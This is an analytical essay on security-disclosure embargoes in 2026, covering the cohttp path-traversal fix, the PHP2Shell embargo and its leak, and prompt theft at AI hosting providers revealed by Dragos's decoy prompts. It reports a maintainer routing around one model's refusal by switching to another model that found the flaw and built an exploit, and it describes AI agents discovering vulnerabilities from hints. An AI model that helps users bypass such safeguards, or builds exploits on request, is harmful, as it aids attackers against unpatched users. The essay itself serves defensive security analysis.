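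Benchmarks also make the uninformed agent's job easier than it is in practice. At CyberGym's level 0, the agent is told which program to examine, and that program always contains a flaw. A real attacker has to choose among thousands of programs, and searching many of them would waste money. But real attackers can search for longer than a benchmark run, since an embargo lasts for weeks, and many of them can search at once. When Wang and colleagues extended ExploitGym's time limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview kept succeeding on more tasks well after the two-hour mark.

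I would expect secrecy to protect an obscure program better than a popular one that many people's agents are already searching.

### The cohttp fix

In August 2026 a maintainer made one of the strongest claims so far about hints. cohttp, an OCaml library, helps programs serve files from a folder over the web. According to OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), the library cleaned up the path in a visitor's request before fully decoding it. A suitably encoded request could therefore reach files on the server outside that folder, a flaw known as path traversal. OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) rates its severity at 8.7 out of 10.

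Anil Madhavapeddy described the cohttp fix on 22 August in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*. The report had arrived on a private Slack channel on 11 August, through the trading firm Jane Street, and the finder had used Anthropic's Claude Fable. The fix became public on 14 August. The advisory dates the release to 20 August, while Madhavapeddy's post gives it as "today", but the difference does not affect the argument.

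Before studying the patch closely, Madhavapeddy asked an agent to investigate how the affected code handled paths. Claude Fable refused, because Madhavapeddy was not part of Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for approved defenders. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, did as asked and found several related problems. Madhavapeddy's agent also built an exploit that worked against a local test server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy concluded that a person who knew "roughly what it was about" could have been attacking servers well before the public patch.

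A rough description was enough for the agent to find this flaw. The description was fairly generous, though, because the agent had both the type of problem and the code to look at. That is close to CyberGym's level 1 and more than most rumours contain. The test was also a single case with no comparison. Running the same agent on the same code without mentioning paths would have shown how much the hint contributed, and running it on sound code with a false hint would have shown how often it raises false alarms. The flaw may have been so easy to find that the hint hardly mattered, in which case secrecy was protecting even less than Madhavapeddy thought.

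In 88% of cases in ExploitGym, OpenAI's default safety filters blocked GPT-5.5 before it could use any tool, and in the rest it made no progress towards an attack. Filters can evidently work on the model that has them, but they did not stop Madhavapeddy, who switched to another model, and they would not have stopped an attacker who did the same.

### Ten minutes after the fix

Madhavapeddy then made the fix public so that more people could look at it before the release. About ten minutes later, matching probes reached the website of Madhavapeddy, who concluded that automated tools were monitoring public code repositories and acting on what they found.

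That may be right, but timing alone is weak evidence here. Automated scanners look for path traversal all over the internet and routinely try encoded paths. Other flaws also gave people reasons to scan for it. Vyas's (2026) *CVE-2026-71313 rclone*, a public report filed on 7 August, describes a path-traversal flaw in rclone, a tool for copying files to online storage. JuliaLang's *Path traversal in the HTTP.jl static file server via separator/absolute path segments* describes another, in a web server for the Julia language, which also came from handling an encoded path in the wrong order.

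The probes are less surprising if the site often got them. If they arrived at random an average of once a day, the chance of seeing at least one in any given ten minutes would be 0.7%, and a coincidence would be hard to believe. At one an hour the chance would be 15%, and at ten an hour 81%. These figures are rough because scans tend to come in bursts. Madhavapeddy could settle much of the question by counting similar requests in the weeks before 14 August. Logs from servers with no connection to OCaml would also help. If they showed the same requests in the same ten minutes, somebody was probably scanning the whole internet and the timing was a coincidence.

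Even if the probes followed from the fix, we can't tell from the logs who or what sent them. A simple script could watch for code changes that mention paths and send a standard list of requests to the maintainer's website. Automated watchers are plausible. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, introduces research into fixes that are public in a project's main code but missing from its released versions, and says that finding them used to be very hard and is now very easy. This makes Madhavapeddy's explanation more likely but doesn't confirm it.

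The post also conflates two problems. The agent test involved a hint, but the probes, if they were a response to anything, were a response to the complete fix, which anyone could read for six days before the release. Attackers studied patches long before AI models could help them, and the patch is the most informative part of CyberGym's level 3. The probes came after the private period had ended, so they are evidence against publishing a fix before the release, but not much evidence about whether the three days of secrecy had worked. Chainguard's discovery of a PHP2Shell vulnerability after a tip is closer to what Madhavapeddy had in mind.

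Some of the distinctions disappeared as the story spread. Willison (2026) wrote that OCaml projects, in the plural, were seeing attempted exploits within minutes of a patch, although the post describes one fix and one website. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that "a mere rumor of an exploit" is enough for an agent to find it. Madhavapeddy (2026) had already gone further in a short message on 23 August, writing that agents throw embargoes "out the window" because knowing that a flaw exists now matters more than having the fix.

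The post does offer wider evidence for that view, citing an estimate that the mean time from patch to exploitation fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days in 2026. On average, then, attacks now start before the patch. This is a good reason to doubt that embargoes keep attackers out, but the average covers only vulnerabilities that somebody exploited and doesn't show how the attackers learned of them. The post's example of marimo, a tool for writing Python programs, is more relevant. Somebody tried to exploit a flaw in it nine hours after the advisory came out, with no public demonstration to copy, so the written description was apparently enough for the attacker, whether human or machine.

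### Proposed remedies, and what they would have changed

Madhavapeddy argues that a mailing-list question or an odd change on a forgotten branch of the code can now alert somebody else's agent. A reader of Schneier lists the post's proposals as developing fixes privately, releasing new versions continuously and "virtual patching", where a service in front of a website blocks requests that match an attack, even though the software behind it still has the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) also describes the post as a call for faster patching and release.

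Private development would have made the clearest difference to cohttp, because it would have removed the six days between the fix becoming public and the release of the fixed version. But it also means fewer people can check the work. Madhavapeddy had made the fix public to get more reviewers, and *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* credits three people besides Madhavapeddy with reviewing it. Linux developers, who also make many of their fixes in public, face the same choice. For a fix of modest size, inviting a few reviewers into a private repository seems better, although it means trusting each of them to keep the vulnerability secret.

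Faster release helps only if the new version reaches the people who run the software. Google can push small updates directly to Chrome, but as Madhavapeddy points out, the maintainers of OCaml software do not control the machines that use it. Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* page lists cohttp as vulnerable in every version of the Linux distribution that it covers. The page must have appeared after the fix, because the CVE ID came out on 29 August, nine days after the release. An organisation that waits for CVE IDs before deciding what to update would also have lost those nine days. Programs that restrict access by path need more than the update, because they have to call the release's new path-cleaning function themselves.

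Maintainers' time is also limited. Rclone's maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, wrote in a reply quoted by Willison that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. CVE IDs that used to take two or three days were taking three to four weeks. OCaml's workload seems to have grown too. The OCaml Security Team (2026) counted ten advisories in the first half of the year, and the cohttp advisory in August was number 16. In a May 2026 paper that Madhavapeddy quotes, Pesoli and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is now how fast defenders can fix things. If so, publishing sooner would not by itself get fixes out sooner, and projects would need more reviewers or better tools.

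Virtual patching could have protected cohttp's users without making them wait for an update, because the dangerous requests were easy to recognise. It works much better for flaws like this one than for flaws an attacker can trigger in many ways. But it also spreads information about the flaw. Whoever writes the blocking rule has to know about the flaw, and a customer or attacker who can read the rule, or work out which requests it blocks, learns what type of flaw it is and roughly where to look. An agent needed little more than that to find the flaw in cohttp.

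## PHP2Shell: ten weeks of secrecy and a broken embargo

The embargo on the two PHP vulnerabilities known as PHP2Shell lasted from 11 August to 21 October 2026. A security firm found one of the flaws with an AI model, and other groups soon found the same root cause. Another company found the flaw overnight after hearing only that a PHP disclosure was coming. Nearly 100 vendors were preparing for the release when the news was leaked, as far as anyone has shown, by people rather than AI agents.

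### AI models in PHP's report queue

PHP's security team was already using AI models on unfixed vulnerabilities, with permission. AI tools have made reports so easy to write that, according to Daubois, the team could not realistically keep up by hand. Earlier in 2026, the team used Anthropic's Claude Mythos to scan PHP's code, having gained access mostly through contacts at Alpha-Omega, an organisation that supports open-source security. It later added OpenAI's Daybreak Red to validate and sort reports.

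Between 1 July and mid-October the team closed 106 reports and published 15 vulnerabilities, a ratio of about seven to one. Someone has to read every report to find the few that matter, so a team this small wants a model's help. People still made every final decision, and a team member tried to reproduce each analysis before the reporter heard about it.

Using Daybreak Red probably added little risk for PHP2Shell. OpenAI had independently found the same root cause and helped lead the response, so it would have known about the vulnerability even if its model had not read the reports. For the other reports in the queue, using the model did add OpenAI as a recipient. GitHub was already one, because the team asks researchers to file reports through GitHub's advisory form. But PHP has assigned its own CVE IDs since 2019, so it does not have to wait for GitHub to issue them, which can take weeks.

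### The flaw PHP knew about in 2024

PHP limits how much memory each web request can use. In the first vulnerability, CVE-2026-109618, a request that reached this limit at a particular moment could leave half-finished data inside PHP. PHP would later treat the data as valid and corrupt its own memory. On servers that run PHP inside the Apache web server (mod_php), a stranger could trigger this before any of the website's own code ran. With PHP-FPM, which runs PHP as a separate service, the known attack had to go through the website's code.

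In the second flaw, CVE-2026-109619, a fatal error at the wrong point could leave PHP pointing to memory that had belonged to an earlier request. A later request handled by the same process could then use that memory. The person who reported the flaw used it to run code on a server with a real application. Both flaws affected versions as far back as PHP 5.4, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026), and PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known.

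The PHP Foundation traces the memory problem to a 2024 audit of PHP by the security firm Quarkslab. A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the problem while fixing one of the reported issues. The team suspected that an attack might be possible but found no way to carry one out. It worked on several fixes, but all had drawbacks. One might break existing programs, another might let attackers crash servers in new ways, and others would have required changes to many extensions that outsiders maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted over many months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure", and the team has begun to allow majority decisions.

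As with F5's flaw, the early assessment was based on what people had managed to do with the flaw, and much more turned out to be possible. There was also no deadline. A limit like Project Zero's 90 days starts when an outsider sends a report, but the person who noticed this flaw worked for the project, and nobody outside was waiting to publish. For most of the period since 2024, secrecy had mainly kept a disagreement about the flaw out of public view. Once outsiders brought PHP a working attack, the team fixed the flaw in ten weeks, and secrecy protected users while the fix was built and distributed.

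### Two reports on the same day

On 30 July 2026 Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as part of OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme that connects security researchers with the maintainers of open-source software. On 11 August Calif researcher Ryan A reported an attack that let a stranger run code on a PHP server. In the interview *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, who works on AI and security at the PHP Foundation, says Calif emailed to ask for an urgent meeting and showed the team a minimal exploit running in a container. He says everyone who saw it agreed that the problem was real.

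OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. On 24 August, the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

The Foundation calls OpenAI's report independent, and nobody has suggested that one group copied the other. But Calif was using an OpenAI model in an OpenAI programme while OpenAI's own staff were examining the same project. Both groups had much the same reason to look at PHP and probably used similar tools, so they were more likely to find the same flaw than two unconnected groups would be. It is also not very surprising that they reported it on the same day. If both were certain to report within the first 12 days of the audit, and every day was equally likely, their dates would match about one time in 12.

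Wiz's work is better evidence that outsiders could find the flaw, since OpenAI credits Wiz with discovering both vulnerabilities independently. But Wiz's report came 13 days after the first two, and people outside all these groups may have needed much longer. The fault had been in PHP for more than a decade without anyone reporting a way to exploit it, and then three groups did so within two weeks. Better models are an obvious explanation, but so is the fact that several skilled teams were searching PHP at once, and the two are hard to separate.

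The Foundation does not credit the earlier Mythos scan with finding the attack, although PHP's developers already knew about the underlying problem. It is unclear how long the scan ran or what the team asked the model to do, so the result is poor evidence about which model is better. It does suggest that a serious vulnerability can remain after a scan, even by a model that led the field in security work at the time.

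### Why the fix needed so many recipients

The repair was slow because the same mistake could occur in many places in PHP's code. Dusch says in the interview that missing one would have meant another release. A few full-time developers, paid by the Foundation, dropped their other work to work on the repair.

The PHP project publishes source code, but most users get PHP from other sources. Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the maintainers of the official container images turn that code into installable software, and others build on those images. The team helped coordinate fixes for versions that PHP no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts the team did not know how to reach. Cloudflare and other companies that filter web traffic got early notice so they could write rules to block attacks on sites that were slow to update.

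By October, close to 100 vendors were working to the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board. If a couple of dozen people at each vendor could see the report, as *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* estimates for a single company, more than 2,000 people had some of the information. This is a rough figure, since some vendors would have told just one or two engineers. The embargo held until two days before the intended release.

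### How the news got out

PHP had planned to release the fixes on Thursday 22 October. The two CVE IDs began to circulate online at around 15:00 UTC on 20 October. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the first public mention to a post on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The user petecooper cited a "reliable source" for two PHP vulnerabilities that would let attackers run code remotely, had a severity score of 10 and would be announced in two days. A post on X added the CVE IDs and the claim that every version since PHP 5 was affected.

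Later that day the security firm watchTowr confirmed that the vulnerabilities were real and gave the planned release time. It shared no technical details, but it removed any doubt that PHP was worth searching. PHP then moved the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* quotes Petecooper's apology. Petecooper had wanted to warn people who follow PHP's regular release cycle, did not know about the embargo, and had heard about the vulnerabilities from a contact. This explains the most visible post, but other users were also leaking information, and nobody has publicly identified the contact. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, says news had started to leak on the Monday, a day before the date in the Foundation's account.

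None of the evidence points to an AI agent. The leak gave a date, a severity score and reference numbers, the kind of details that a message to vendors would include. It didn't mention the memory limits or fatal errors that filled the reports the security team's models might have read. It also gave the score as 10, while PHP's was 9.2. This looks more like news that people had passed along than text copied from PHP's tracker. An agent at one of the vendors could still have exposed the information to the contact.

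Calif revealed more than the rumours had. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) quotes the Foundation as writing that Calif "mistakenly published a video" of its exploit working against several targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies kept circulating, and Greig's article links to one on another person's X account, so it is fairly certain that the video became public. The Foundation is the only source for the claim that Calif published it by mistake, but the deletion is consistent with that claim, and Calif had little to gain from breaking an embargo so close to its end.

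The Foundation also believes that the video sped up other people's work on exploits. This is plausible because the video added technical details to a rumour that had almost none. Several supposed exploits were circulating by the evening of 20 October, although the Foundation did not find one that worked. Dusch checked some of the screenshots on social media and found that several of the attacks they showed worked only against specially modified containers.

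| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of the memory problem |
| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the same root cause |
| 24 August | Wiz reports more ways to attack it |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 12 October | PHP reserves the two CVE IDs |
| 16 October | Chainguard hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw that night |
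| 17 October | Chainguard gets the full details; an Amazon decoy server records an exploit attempt |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE IDs begin to circulate |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes images with the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled time of the coordinated release |

### What Chainguard found from a tip

Chainguard publishes ready-to-run software images, so it needed the patch early, like other distributors. But Lorenc says the company had found the flaw before it received any details. Barnes (2026) summarises his account in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night the company found the same issue using its own tools and a frontier AI model, with a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. The full details arrived on Saturday and matched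 some of its findings.

The hint was much smaller than the one in the cohttp test, where the agent knew the type of flaw and had the affected code. Chainguard knew only the name of a very large program and could infer that it contained something serious. Calif and Wiz had needed no tip, so the hint may have mattered mainly because it made Chainguard look at PHP that night. With a rumour like this, an attacker knows which program to search and has a reason to keep going if the first attempt fails.

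The only public evidence that the search was easy is Lorenc's own account, and Lorenc had a decision to defend. Chainguard's staff were also experienced and may have recognised a promising result that a beginner would have dismissed. It would help to know how many times they ran the model, how many false leads it produced and what their exploit could do. Getting an attack to work on a test machine is much easier than getting it to work on ordinary web servers, as the weeks after the release showed.

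### The dispute over the early release

Chainguard published its fixed images six hours and 19 minutes before the scheduled release, and anyone could download them, not just its customers. According to Lorenc, several security vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed by Tuesday night that they were seeing exploits in the wild. Lorenc decided to release after a video call with several other researchers. He cited the vendors' reports, the amount of information already public, and how little effort Chainguard had needed to find the flaw and build an exploit.

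Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, replied that there had been no confirmed exploits. Vendors in the group's Slack channel had reported only people "probing, trying to exploit". Adermann also said that Chainguard made the decision unilaterally, without any communication with the PHP team. Lorenc says that Chainguard notified the group immediately. Both may be right, since Chainguard could have told the group about its decision without consulting the people who run the embargo. Neither has said exactly who heard about it or when.

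Lorenc has some support on the principle. CERT/CC considers an embargo effectively over once there is evidence of attacks, and PHP had named active exploitation as a reason to release sooner. The disagreement is about whether failed attempts count. Barnes sides with the Foundation and argues that no embargo would last if probing could end it, because someone is always probing. That is true of ordinary scans, but even a failed request shows that its sender knows something about theflaw if the request was built for one that is still unpublished.

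By this standard there was evidence of attacks before Chainguard acted. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first suspicious request on the company's decoy servers to 21:57 UTC on 20 October. It was one of a group of requests that tried to use up a server's memory, which was consistent with either an attack on the first vulnerability or a cruder attempt to crash a server. Amazon's decoys recorded attempts from about 02:00 the next morning, varied enough to suggest several attackers. Amazon could not tell whether these attempts would have worked on real servers. So "probing" was too mild a word, and "exploits in the wild" probably led people to imagine successful attacks, which nobody had seen.

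Chainguard's early release gave about six hours of protection to website owners who saw the images at 07:41 and could switch to them immediately. Most owners could not, because they were waiting for Debian or a hosting company, and some of the distributors were still packaging the fix. Meanwhile, as the Foundation pointed out, an attacker could take the images apart and compare them with the old version.

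The decoy servers recorded little sign that many attackers did so in those hours. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates the first related activity on its sensors to 08:36, 55 minutes after Chainguard's release, but OffSeq and Amazon had seen attempts much earlier. OffSeq's decoys also received attempts against a PHP feature that tracks file uploads, which PHP's public advisory recommended turning off. Those attempts began at 16:21, more than two hours after the coordinated release. They came from only five addresses, but the timing suggests that these attackers learned from the official publication. Chainguard's early release therefore probably did less damage than the Foundation feared and probably also prevented little.

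But Chainguard could not have known that at the time, and deciding alone is a problem whatever the result. Suppose 100 recipients judge the evidence independently, and each has a 1% chance of concluding that it justifies an early release. The chance that at least one of them releases early is then about 63%. Recipients talk to each other, so the real figure would differ, but in a large group the most worried member tends to determine the release date. An embargo of this size needs someone with the authority to end it for everybody. PHP's team had kept that role and, according to Adermann, reviewed the embargo repeatedly as new information came in. Chainguard could have pressed the team to release at once, and Lorenc has not explained publicly why that would have been worse than acting alone.

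### The attempt on 17 October

Amazon's best-known observation dates from 17 October, three days before the leak, when someone sent a PHP2Shell exploit to one of its decoy servers. The exploit came through a commercial anonymisation network, which led Amazon's researchers to suspect that the sender was an attacker. They could not tell how the sender had learned about the flaw.

The sender may have belonged to the embargo group. Many recipients had enough information to write test code by then, and Chainguard was helping to test the fixes that same Saturday. But someone testing a fix normally uses their own machine with a known version of PHP, as Calif did when it demonstrated the exploit in a container, and has no reason to attack a stranger's server through an anonymisation network. A recipient who wanted to count vulnerable servers across the internet might do so, and might prefer not to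 be identified. Someone could also have typed the wrong address, or given an AI agent an exploit to test without restricting its network access. No one has admitted to any of these actions.

An attacker is at least as likely. The secret could have leaked privately before it leaked publicly, or somebody could have found the flaw independently, which Chainguard's account of the previous night makes more plausible. The use of an anonymisation network is only slight evidence of an attacker, because researchers use such services too.

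Amazon could probably narrow down where the recorded request came from by comparing it with the test code that Calif, OpenAI, Wiz and Chainguard were using. Exploits often contain arbitrary details that identify their origin. For example, OffSeq detected a later tool that put the label "p2shell" in its requests. A close match with a recipient's code would suggest testing or a leak from that recipient, while a completely different method would make independent discovery more likely.

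The 17 October attempt is the best evidence for Lorenc's side of the dispute, because the sender cannot have been reacting to the public rumours. But Amazon announced it on 22 October, after Chainguard had acted. Lorenc mentions reports from vendors in the group without naming them, so it is unclear whether Amazon was one of them. If the group knew about the attempt by Tuesday night, Adermann's description of what it had seen leaves out something important. Otherwise, the attempt lends some support to Lorenc's conclusion, but Lorenc cannot have based the conclusion on it.

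### After the release

Even before anyone had a reliable exploit, the leak led many organisations to take their websites offline, because they had no patch to install and no details to work from. They included French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna. Cloudflare counted thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions.

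Very few of these attempts seem to have worked in the first days. On 23 October, Greig (2026) reported in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that dozens of experts had told the news site The Record they knew of no successful attack. Most of the public exploits worked only in laboratory conditions. The main obstacle was address space layout randomisation (ASLR), a standard defence that shuffles where a program's data sits in memory so that an attacker cannot predict its location. The security company VulnCheck had found a way around ASLR by then, but its head of exploit development called the work "far from trivial".

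Security companies also used "exploitation" loosely. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, pointed out that some meant targeted attacks by skilled groups, while others were counting mass attempts with tools that did not work. Sophos reported a successful attack and then withdrew the claim. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes a similar retraction by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, which had linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell and then could not confirm that the attackers had got in that way. These experienced companies had a great deal of data and made their mistakes after the details were public, whereas Chainguard had to judge similar reports in one night.

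Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, set up unpatched decoy servers configured to make the attack easy, and by 26 October had recorded 35 cases in which attackers gained control of them. On 28 October GreyNoise recorded the first two successful attacks on its own vulnerable sensors, both from one address, out of more than 209,000 attempts since the release. The security firm Trail of Bits had meanwhile built an exploit but did not publish it. Its chief executive said the exploit worked against ordinary server configurations with ASLR turned on.

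The delay helps show how much protection secrecy provided. Even though everyone had access to the patch, the advisories and AI models, the first successful attacks on decoy servers became known about five days after the release, and those servers were easier to attack than most. Skilled teams were faster, and a skilled attacker might have succeeded unnoticed. But the embargo had kept at least most attackers from starting this work until the patch was nearly ready. Anyone able to read Calif's exploit in August would have had a head start of more than two months.

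On 28 October, Corvin (2026) published the first report of serious damage, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. Hackers linked to China had reportedly used the flaw against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls, in attacks that led to a breach of a network connected to the US government. The report calls for some caution after the retractions by Sophos and Unit 42, although by then there was good evidence that the flaw could be exploited. If the report is correct, PHP2Shell reached beyond ordinary websites to firewalls that contain PHP, whose owners usually have to wait for the manufacturer to supply an update.

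PHP's own fix was not quite complete either. On 23 October the project published another advisory about the upload-tracking feature and recommended keeping it off until the next regular bugfix release. Dusch described the remaining problem as minor and dependent on very particular conditions. Installing the new version alone did not resolve it, but anyone who had followed the earlier advice to turn the feature off was already protected.

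On 22 October, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about one million on a fixed one. Official patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later, and Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Unofficial source-code fixes existed for versions 7.4 to 8.1, but administrators had to know about them and install them by hand.

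## Embargoed reports sent to AI services: the oss-security debate and the Dragos test

PHP's security team chose which AI companies could read its reports. A maintainer who pastes a report into a public AI service also shares it with the service's operator, which has usually promised the reporter nothing, and the maintainer may not know which companies' machines will process the text. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley asked the oss-security mailing list how this affects an embargo.

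Stanley worried mainly about training, writing that the companies behind these services feed prompts and answers back into their training data, which would presumably help other users find the same information later. Stanley asked how long that might take, but gave no example of it happening to a vulnerability. Stanley's tentative rule was not to use AI models on the patch or the advisory for anything under embargo.

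Greg Dahlman replied the same day that most providers collect training data from non-enterprise users by default, but that the timing makes this a minor danger. The lists allow embargoes of at most 14 days, and training a large model takes much longer. Dahlman thought even 90 days was probably too short for training to be the main concern. Dahlman considered the coding tools around the model a bigger risk, and advised Stanley to assume that anyone who receives content may leak it.

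Bachmeyer took the strictest position, arguing that maintainers could use AI on embargoed work only if the model ran on their own machines. In Bachmeyer's view, everyone should assume that using a cloud service breaks the embargo, because such services would become "immensely valuable" targets for attackers if maintainers used them routinely.

Events since April support Bachmeyer's reason better than Stanley's, because attackers have broken into AI services and read customers' prompts. Bachmeyer's rule is harder to apply literally. If every use of a cloud model ended an embargo, one careless paste would force a project to publish a vulnerability before it had a fix. That would probably hurt users more than the paste did. The rule makes more sense as guidance on what to do before anyone sends a report to a cloud model.

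### Training data and stored copies

A report sent to a provider can be exposed if somebody reads a copy the provider has kept, or if a model trained on the report repeats it to another user.

The second requires a long chain of events. Suppose the developer of Framelet, the invented image library, pastes in the report about the false width. The provider has to keep the message, include it in a training set, and finish and release the new model before the fix comes out on day 30. The model then has to retain the detail, and a stranger has to ask a question that brings it out. Language models are much less likely to reproduce text that appeared once in their training data than text that appeared many times. Stanley, Dahlman and Bachmeyer cited no case of a model giving away an embargoed report.

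Dahlman's argument is weaker for long embargoes. PHP2Shell stayed secret for 71 days, and some of Anthropic's reports have gone unpublished for more than 90 days. The argument may also be weaker for embargoes that include many vendors, because they could submit the same report repeatedly. If dozens of the vendors preparing for PHP2Shell had pasted the same notice into the same AI service, its training data could have contained dozens of near-identical copies.

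Whether the provider may train on a report depends largely on the account. Campus Technology's *Study* (2025) describes research by the security company Harmonic Security, which noted that many free services openly reserve the right to train on what users type. Of the users it studied, 63.8% of those using ChatGPT and 75% of those using Claude were not on enterprise plans. Security data, such as penetration test results, made up 6.9% of the sensitive prompts. These figures are almost two years old, but they make it plausible that some reports go into accounts with the weakest terms.

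Bug-bounty platforms, which handle the reports that companies pay researchers for, face the same question on a larger scale. In February 2026, after researchers asked whether HackerOne was training AI on their work, its chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that it did not train generative models on their submissions, either itself or through suppliers. That answers Stanley's worry but not Bachmeyer's, because a model can read a report without being trained on it, and an intruder could still steal any copy that remains.

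Secrets do get into training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The scan did not cover private prompts or test whether any model would repeat the credentials.

A stored copy is dangerous much sooner, because an intruder can read it as soon as it exists, and a 14-day embargo does not prevent that.

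### Two million prompts with decoys inside

Dragos, an industrial security company, ran a test that shows outsiders reading prompts. According to Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Dragos researchers sent about two million prompts containing decoys to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The decoys were web addresses and credentials that appeared nowhere else, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. If anyone used one, they or their software must have read the prompt. Dragos could trace each use to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

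Attackers had broken into at least three companies that host models, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attackers stole every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attackers tested some keys within hours, looked for stored files and more passwords, and tried to create new user accounts to keep their access.

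A couple of hundred keys leaked from two million prompts, or about one in 10,000. That average would mislead a maintainer because it covers many services over several months, and during the bad periods at that one provider the rate was 100%.

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos inferred that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived, though the provider has not confirmed this. A promise to delete a prompt after the model has answered does not protect the prompt if someone copies it on arrival. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked Zero Data Retention (ZDR), a setting under which the provider is not supposed to store prompts or answers after processing them.

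Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

One marketplace sends each customer's request to the cheapest seller of access to a model. These sellers could read the requests without breaking in, and some recorded them and searched them for secrets. One seller, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. Dragos also found that a router, a service that forwards requests to whichever company will run the model, was quietly sending some of its traffic to this marketplace. The router's operator says it has stopped doing so.

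A Chinese AI lab's systems, which Dragos did notலink to a named company, opened the secret addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models, and in about two-thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection". They did so even when the request went through an American company that resells the lab's models. One large American provider was still visiting a secret address more than two months after a single request to its search service.

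In one case, someone posted a secret web address in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt containing it. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the address. Dragos had told the provider only its first eight characters, so whoever posted it had found the rest in a stored copy. The Hacker News infers that this was a copy of the full prompt, but the address could also have come from a security log that kept only web addresses. The people in the chat may have been employees investigating Dragos's complaint. Even if so, the provider had kept text from the prompt in searchable form for more than three weeks.

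### From the coding tool to the company that runs the model

Framelet's report could leak even if the developer never pastes it into an AI tool. Dahlman quoted a statement on the forum of Cursor, an AI coding tool, that its agent can read files without asking and that Cursor restricts reading only for files the user has listed. If the report is in a folder the agent can open, the agent may read it while working on something else and send parts of it to the model.

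The request may then go through a router. OpenRouter, a large one, passes requests to a pool of outside companies. Each company along the way can see the whole prompt and answer. When Dragos traced about 2,000 routes through AI services, several hundred included a system it could not identify. A developer using an ordinary product may not know that any of these companies exist. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that an incident at the hosting company Fireworks AI exposed users' conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking product.

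On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. OpenRouter said the tests had shown no breach of its own systems. It did not name the three providers, which may not be the same three that attackers had broken into.

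Several companies have described their own incidents, some before OpenRouter's announcement. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) collects the accounts from Together AI, Phala and Novita. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a break-in on 8 November, and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises a notice from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Keeping a no-retention promise would have protected the prompts in some of these incidents but not in others.

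| Company | How it exposed prompts | Would deleting them after processing have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An intruder downloaded stored samples of customers' prompts | Yes |
| Phala | An intruder on a server could read requests during processing, from 21 October to 8 November | No |
| NEAR AI | An intruder on a server could have watched requests during processing | No |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests on to MiniMax's own service | Only if every later company also deleted them |
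| MiniMax | A security system copied web addresses out of prompts, stored them and opened some | Yes, if the promise covered security logs |

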